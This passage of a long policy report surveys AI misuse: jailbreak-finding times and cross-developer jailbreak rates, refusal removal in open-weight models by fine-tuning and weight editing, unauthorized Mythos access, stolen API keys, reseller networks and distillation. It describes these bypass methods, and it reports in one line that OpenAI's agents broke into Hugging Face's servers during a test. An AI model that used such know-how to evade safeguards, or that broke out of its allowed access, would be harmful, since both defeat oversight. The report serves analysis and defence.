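Its later systems took longer to break. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the two-classifier design to answer every question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the first replacement, after 100 hours, and none for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of combined work. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort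 and automated tools.

### The UK institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, when AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they tested, but some models took much longer than earlier ones. Finding one that produced help with biological weapons took about ten minutes on one model and about seven hours on another released six months later.

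Developers protect some subjects better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that, on one model in the same programme of tests, getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Strong safeguards against questions about pathogens are therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles fraud.

In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got past OpenAI's cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI made changes in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether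 the changes worked.

The institute then tested GPT-5.6 Sol several times before its launch in July and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which relays this from OpenAI's system card, adds that OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks the institute reported. This suggests that fixing known jailbreaks didn't make new ones especially hard to find. Lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI had meanwhile spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

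A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But developers can't count on this loss. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable, and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's performance on hacking benchmarks intact.

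### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

AISI mostly doesn't name the companies when it publishes its times, and developers usually compare a new model only with their own earlier models. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities. They adapted the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

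They tested the combinations on harmful requests from a set of 360, with 72 on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests were openly malicious, and the rest were technical questions with little legitimate use. Each combination first had to succeed on at least half of a small sample from one subject, and then on at least half of a larger sample. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that subject.

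| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones. On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, so someone who concentrated on Grok could probably have done better.

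The cost figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for cyber requests on Grok. An attacker refused by Claude can try Grok instead, which matters for any policy that relies on safeguards.

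Newer models aren't automatically safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as weak or weaker in the other four subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model also available through a hosted service, did worse in a separate FAR.AI test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that simple attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

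FAR.AI thinks the companies with weaker safeguards could catch up by adopting methods their competitors already use and describe publicly. It attributes the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. The researchers couldn't tell how much each layer contributed, because they could see only whether the complete system answered.

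### How much a clean result proves

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than they look. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less likely, but they don't show that there are none.

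The grading adds some uncertainty too. Timm and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model to judge the answers, and checked it against human verdicts on 600 examples. It rarely marked a failure as a success, but it missed 24% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes from every biology jailbreak, even one that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The miss rate must have been lower for some, since the researchers found ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But finding none in biology is weaker evidence that a model resists jailbreaks than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11% of successes. The researchers checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

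A more serious limitation is that every attack in the study was fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out automated search and other methods that adapt to the model's responses because they were too expensive to run at this scale. The researchers say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026, AISI announced one, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that automatically produces universal jailbreaks for well-defended models.

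FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them for both. The results are compatible because AISI's experts could adjust their attacks as they went along, and did at least some of their work before OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks they had reported. But a skilled attacker could clearly spend less than FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours, so an expert would have had to charge more than $2,300 an hour for it to cost that much.

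MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has complained that organisations' test results are hard to compare because they use different sets of attacks and label the results inconsistently. These studies are also hard to compare, since a dollar spent on random combinations isn't equivalent to an hour of an expert's time or an hour of a volunteer's. They do agree that some companies' models have become much harder to jailbreak on the subjects those companies protect most, but none found a model that resisted every kind of attack.

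### Models released since September 2026

There is much less evidence about the newest models. AISI's blog had listed no jailbreak times for them by late November. In December, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and includes recent models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

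Drawing on a TechCrunch article, iAfrica reports figures from the tracker, most of which measure something other than jailbreaks by users. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that somebody else's AI system will follow them. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A model that resists prompt injection may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks by its own user, so Argon's low score doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

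The tracker's one finding about misuse by users is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica doesn't say by how much or for which models. If this applies to the best-defended models, a person who keeps trying has a better chance than FAR.AI's fixed prompts suggest, unless the provider notices the attempts and closes the account first.

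## Removing the safeguards from open-weight models

An open-weight model lacks the account checks, classifiers and monitoring that protect a hosted one, and its developer can't impose them after release, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The developer can publish a safer version later, but users can keep the old one. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which users can remove.

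Some open-weight models refuse so little that nobody needs to alter them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped to develop exploits without refusing when the UK and US governments' AI institutes tested it.

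### The LLaMA leak

Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Researchers could apply for a copy under a non-commercial licence, and Meta approved them case by case. Approved users received the weights themselves, whereas approved users of Mythos can only use the model on Anthropic's servers.

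About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. The leak probably didn't require breaking into Meta's systems, because any approved recipient could have passed the files on.

LLaMA was a raw text predictor that Meta hadn't trained to refuse anything, so the approval process was the main protection against misuse. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. The leak's lasting effect is hard to judge because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost everybody that July and allowed commercial use. People who wanted to alter a Llama model could then start from a legitimate copy.

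### How people remove refusals

One method is to train the model further until it stops refusing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, describes two kinds of data that people use for this. One contains harmful material, which makes the model better at producing it. The other leaves out refusals and moralising, so the model learns to answer everything. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training can make a model less safe even when the user doesn't intend it.

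The other method, which grew out of research into how refusal works, is to edit the weights directly. It needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. A language model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal in each model largely depended on a single "direction", a particular pattern in the numbers.

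To test this, Arditi and colleagues suppressed the pattern and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but answered many more with the pattern suppressed. When the researchers added the pattern instead, the models refused harmless requests too. One refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the suppression permanent by editing a model's weights, with little effect on its other abilities.

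The edit worked better on some models than on others. When tested with their developers' standing instructions in place, edited Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave harmful answers about 80% of the time, while edited Llama 2 models did so between 4% and 23% of the time. These instructions offer little protection, however, because whoever runs the model can change or remove them.

Later researchers found that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of their results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the direction for refusal is separate from one that represents harmfulness, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful internally while answering it. A provider could in principle use that representation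 to block the answer, but someone running the model at home has no reason to.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but adjusting the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a simplification, though it works well enough to remove most refusals. Some components of refusal remain after the edit, which may be one reason altered models still refuse some requests.

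### The people who publish altered models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered and published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The fullest count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It identifies 3,471 altered models and 8,164 copies that other users had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers.

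That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

Making altered models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced altered models, and 61% of these published only one. It found a similar number of accounts that repackaged them, but three of these made 52% of the copies. Some repackagers take requests, and the largest has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

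Removing an original from Hugging Face therefore does little to make the model unavailable. 10a Labs suggests action against the few large repackagers would have more effect. Such action might slow the supply of new copies for a while, but the work is largely automated, so other people could take it over. One of the three largest accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says copies survive elsewhere, but doesn't count them.

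Removing safeguards has also become much easier. Editing a model's weights used to require some knowledge of its internal workings, but in November 2025 a free tool automated the process. The number of altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. The tool accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026, leaving roughly 155 a month made in other ways. It probably caused much of the increase, but output was apparently rising without it too.

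These models mostly comply with harmful requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, profiled 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs' summary. A model's label therefore doesn't guarantee that it will answer everything. Even when a model complies, its answer may not be useful. A small model asked for an exploit, for example, may produce code that doesn't work.

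The number of people who use altered models is harder to estimate. 10a Labs counted pages on Hugging Face rather than downloads, and many of those pages may have had few visitors. An AI model sorted them, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements. The study also left out private collections and Chinese sharing sites. TecnoAndroid, in *AI* (2026), reports more than 6,000 directly edited models on Hugging Face by September. That total isn't directly comparable with 10a Labs' count, which also included models altered through training.

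Software built on altered models gives some indication of demand for them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its classifier labelled 25% of them explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of this growth came before the automatic editing tool, while altered models were becoming easier to install. Inconvenience seems to have held developers back more than a shortage of altered models did.

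Hardware still limits which models individuals can run. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop or gaming computer, while the strongest open-weight models need far more expensive machines. This limit is temporary for any given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best available performance within a year.

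People can also rent a large altered model instead of running one. In September 2026, Abliteration.ai began selling access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company presents the service as a way for security teams to imitate attackers, and offers customers a filter they can configure. It had no robust identity checks at launch. Like any provider of hosted models, such a company could keep logs and close accounts, so its customers are easier to control than people who run the weights themselves.

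### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

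The researchers next tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant biology text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The result is encouraging, although an attacker with more data, money or patience could train the models further than the researchers did.

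The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it. An attacker who already has the right documents can therefore get help understanding them. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't protect models already public. It would probably work less well for hacking than for biology, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skill it needs to exploit them.

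Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make the safeguards hard to remove. The developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards built this way survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack setup could defeat both. The original tests had mostly shown resistance to the specific attacks the developers tried. Untested attacks may also work on hosted models, but their providers can respond to new attacks, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate every attack before release.

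Some companies are working on safeguards that sit outside the model. The French developer Mistral has released a small classifier that screens text and images for people who run open-weight models, according to The Next Web. It can help a business keep customers from misusing its chatbot, but someone who runs the model themselves to get harmful answers can leave the classifier out.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

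The danger from an altered model depends on how capable the original was. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index combining many benchmarks, then counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

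This method favors open-weight models, because one can count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers focus more on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the index may leave those out.

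In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When models attacked simulated company networks without human help, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

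AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate applies only to hacking. Epoch's measure of hacking ability put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened.

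Open-weight models that are only a short time behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, also performed significantly below the newest models.

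If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because open-weight developers kept up with earlier improvements but may take longer to match larger ones.

However, an open-weight model can be dangerous before it catches up. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either of the two Claude models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude,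 although AISI found the DeepSeek model noticeably weaker on these networks.

### The case for releasing weights

Open weights have substantial benefits for honest users. A hospital or law firm can run a model without sending confidential data to an outside company. The developer can't later change or withdraw that copy, which protects users who depend on it but also means that a dangerous model can't be recalled. Researchers can study how models work, as Arditi and colleagues did, and AISI uses open-weight models for some of its own safety research.

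Companies made this case publicly in July 2026, when US officials were considering banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models. In an open letter organised by Microsoft, they argued that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one provider. They acknowledged that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed prohibition. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies had signed by early August. Many of them, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, would benefit commercially from wider use of open-weight models.

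Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he disagreed that they make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

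The best evidence for the defensive argument comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to GLM-5.2. An access programme for verified defenders might have solved the same problem, but a two-day application process is little help to a company already under attack.

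Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's argument is strongest for software companies that can fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to all their users, and much weaker for biology. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence against it would take years.

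## Reaching a restricted model without permission

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a person who wants the newest abilities still needs a hosted model. If the provider has barred them, they have to get access before they can try a jailbreak. Some people get in through a contractor or employee who already has access. Others steal a customer's API key, pay a reseller or open accounts under false names.

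### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model the day it was announced. The forum was a Discord channel for people who gather intelligence on unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

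*Tymoteusz's Shortform* quotes a Bloomberg report that one member of the group had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company for which they had done contract work. The group then guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool that hackers had used to get into Mercor.

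Knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group guessed the address and presumably used the contractor's access to get its requests accepted. In that case, the contractor's permissions were too broad, because a person approved to evaluate some Anthropic models could also reach one reserved for others. A system that checked permission separately for each model would have refused the requests even at the right address.

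Anthropic has confirmed little of this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its core systems. According to VKTR, the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

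Accounts of what the group did with Mythos come from the group itself. The members reportedly described themselves as curious and said they had been building simple websites. One claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos in April, but not of what the members did at other times. Tom's Hardware suggests that they chose simple tasks to avoid Anthropic's notice. This would have been sensible, because a classifier that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag a request for a website.

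Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The formula for a crowd of jailbreakers applies here too. Suppose that 3,000 people have access and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The probability that at least one of them does so is

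1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

The chance of a leak is still 78% with half as many people, so a provider has to plan for one even if it keeps the access list fairly short. Lindner also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. A state could recruit or bribe a contractor, but he offered no evidence that one had.

A provider can also approve an organisation that its government distrusts. Anthropic let SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, use Mythos through Glasswing until the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off over alleged ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which relays a WIRED report. SK Telecom denied the ties.

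### Stolen keys

Anyone who holds a customer's API key can use the models that the customer pays for, and the provider's records will show the customer's name. Thieves can often get a key without breaking into anything, because programmers sometimes leave keys in code that they publish.

The best-known case is the network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and in December 2024 its Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of that service. According to Microsoft, they had collected keys that paying customers had exposed publicly, built software that used the keys and got round the service's safeguards, and resold the access. In February 2025 the company named four of the alleged developers, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

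Microsoft divided the participants into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who generated the content. Nobody who bought access had to find a stolen key or a jailbreak, because the seller had handled both. Two access controls had already failed by then, because customers had left their keys where strangers could find them and Microsoft's service had accepted those keys from people who weren't its customers.

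A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website it considered central to the operation. Suspected members of the group then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The lawsuit seems to have disrupted this group, but it did not address other keys still exposed in public code. This account gives only Microsoft's side of a civil case.

Security companies have tried to measure what thieves do with stolen keys. Sysdig, which named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, calculated that a thief who used one victim's cloud account to its limits could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges. Later that year, Permiso measured actual use by deliberately exposing a cloud key online. In two days, strangers used it to send more than 75,000 successful requests, nearly all for sexual role-play. The requests averaged 26 a minute, day and night, so somebody was presumably using the key to run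 a chatbot service for many customers.

Permiso's test involved one key, so we can infer little from it about how many keys thieves are using or what most thieves want. Sexual role-play may be common because providers block it and many people will pay for it. A thief who wanted help with a cyberattack would need far fewer requests and would be harder to notice.

### Resale in countries where a service is barred

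Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes commercial services that get round this rule by reselling access. A reseller opens many accounts with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, then passes its customers' requests through them. The requests then appear to come from account holders in permitted countries.

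One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it, and the network spread its traffic so widely that shutting down any single part would not stop the rest. The check at sign-up failed because a regional block depends on where an account appears to be, which a reseller can choose.

Anthropic later accused Chinese AI developers of using these routes. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg, Anthropic said in September that Moonshot AI had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of secretly owning a reseller through a shell company. The reseller allegedly sold access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

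People who buy access from a reseller also give it their conversations. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained models on Claude transcripts it bought from outside data vendors. A reseller can therefore make money from a customer's conversations as well as from the access it sells them.

This evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic and concerns companies. It doesn't show how many ordinary people in barred countries use resold accounts, or what they use them for. Many of them presumably want help with code or homework and would pay Anthropic directly if it let them.

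### Adversarial distillation

Anthropic objects to the resellers mainly because rival developers use them for *adversarial distillation*, meaning distillation without the permission of the model's developer. The rival sends the closed model many prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as writing code, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the closed model invent practice tasks, or grade the rival model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones. Developers routinely do the same with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

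The rival gets more from each answer when the answer includes the reasoning as well as the result. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

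By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distillation attacks on Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months. The campaigns also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News.

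These totals may show rapid growth, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the campaigns. Its February post doesn't say how long the earlier ones lasted, so nobody can work out a rate from it.

Use per account varied widely. At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts would have sent an average of about 860 requests each that day, or one every 100 seconds. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged about 46 each a day over the three months. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's use would catch Alibaba's operation long before Moonshot's.

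Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly changed what they sent to Claude. In February, Anthropic described distillation traffic as highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. In September, it said the two companies were passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping the answers for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. Real people's questions vary much more than prompts written for training, so this traffic would be harder to pick out. Relaying the requests would also have given customers better answers, which may have been reason enough to do it.

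All of these figures come from Anthropic, which made the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February with high confidence, from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It says the details in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include it, so outsiders can't check it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations.

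Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, published an issue brief called "Adversarial Distillation" on the day of Anthropic's February post, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The complaints support one another to some extent, but they come from companies that compete with the accused, and the Forum represents those companies.

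It is also unclear how much the rivals gained. Anthropic says that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and uses this to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence is a count of exchanges, but measuring their effect would require comparing a model trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them. DeepSeek's share in February was under 1% of the total, so either distillation from Claude contributed little to its models, or a small number of well-chosen answers contributed a lot, or Anthropic missed most of the traffic.

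### Identity checks

Providers can make fake accounts more expensive by asking for identification. If a provider allowed only one account per ID, much as OpenAI planned to do for organisations, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 IDs, plus another for each account the provider closed. Resellers could still pay people to lend their IDs, but they would have to charge more, and some would go out of business.

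Identity checks are much less effective against the other routes. The contractor in the Mythos case was a real person who had permission. A thief can use a verified customer's key, and a reseller can pass a check once and then let strangers use the account. Knowing a user's name also doesn't establish their nationality, which became a problem for Anthropic in June.

Identity checks meant to keep intruders out also put honest users' privacy at risk, because the provider or its contractor then holds another collection of data worth stealing. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside customer-service company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Mercor's breach included personal information about people who had applied for work through the company.

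The checks also exclude people with no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank estimated at about 850 million in 2023. Others have documents but have good reasons not to show them. A dissident, for example, may not want a foreign company to hold a record linking their name to their questions. Many independent jailbreakers, including Pliny, work under pseudonyms, so an identity requirement would make some of them choose between anonymity and legitimate access, and some would presumably go to a reseller.

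### Keys that work on one device

A provider can tie an API key to one device. The device holds a second secret in hardware designed never to release it, and uses that secret to sign each request. The provider checks the signature, so a thief who finds only the key in published code can't use it.

This would have stopped Storm-2139's alleged method of collecting exposed keys. It wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the customer's computer, since that computer would sign the intruder's requests too. It also wouldn't stop a reseller who relays other people's requests through their own device. It is awkward for businesses whose software moves between rented cloud machines all day, and for individuals who work on old or shared computers.

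Short-lived keys, like the weekly ones in Anthropic's cyber programme, are simpler. Replacing keys weekly limits the damage if someone finds one months later in old code. But at the rate Permiso recorded, a thief who stole a key on its first day could still send about 260,000 requests before it expired.

### Controls on vendors

Contractors need some access to do their work, so providers can't simply exclude them. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) said that the group in the Mythos case had used ordinary, well-known techniques, and urged closer scrutiny of AI vendors. It recommended that companies take ordinary precautions by separating a vendor's environment from their other systems, issuing credentials that expire quickly, logging what the vendor does, and regularly reviewing who still needs access.

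Separating the environments would probably have helped most in this case, if the contractor's part of the system had no route to Mythos. Someone checking the logs might have noticed a contractor using a model outside the assignment. The group reportedly used Mythos for two weeks before Bloomberg's article, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed.

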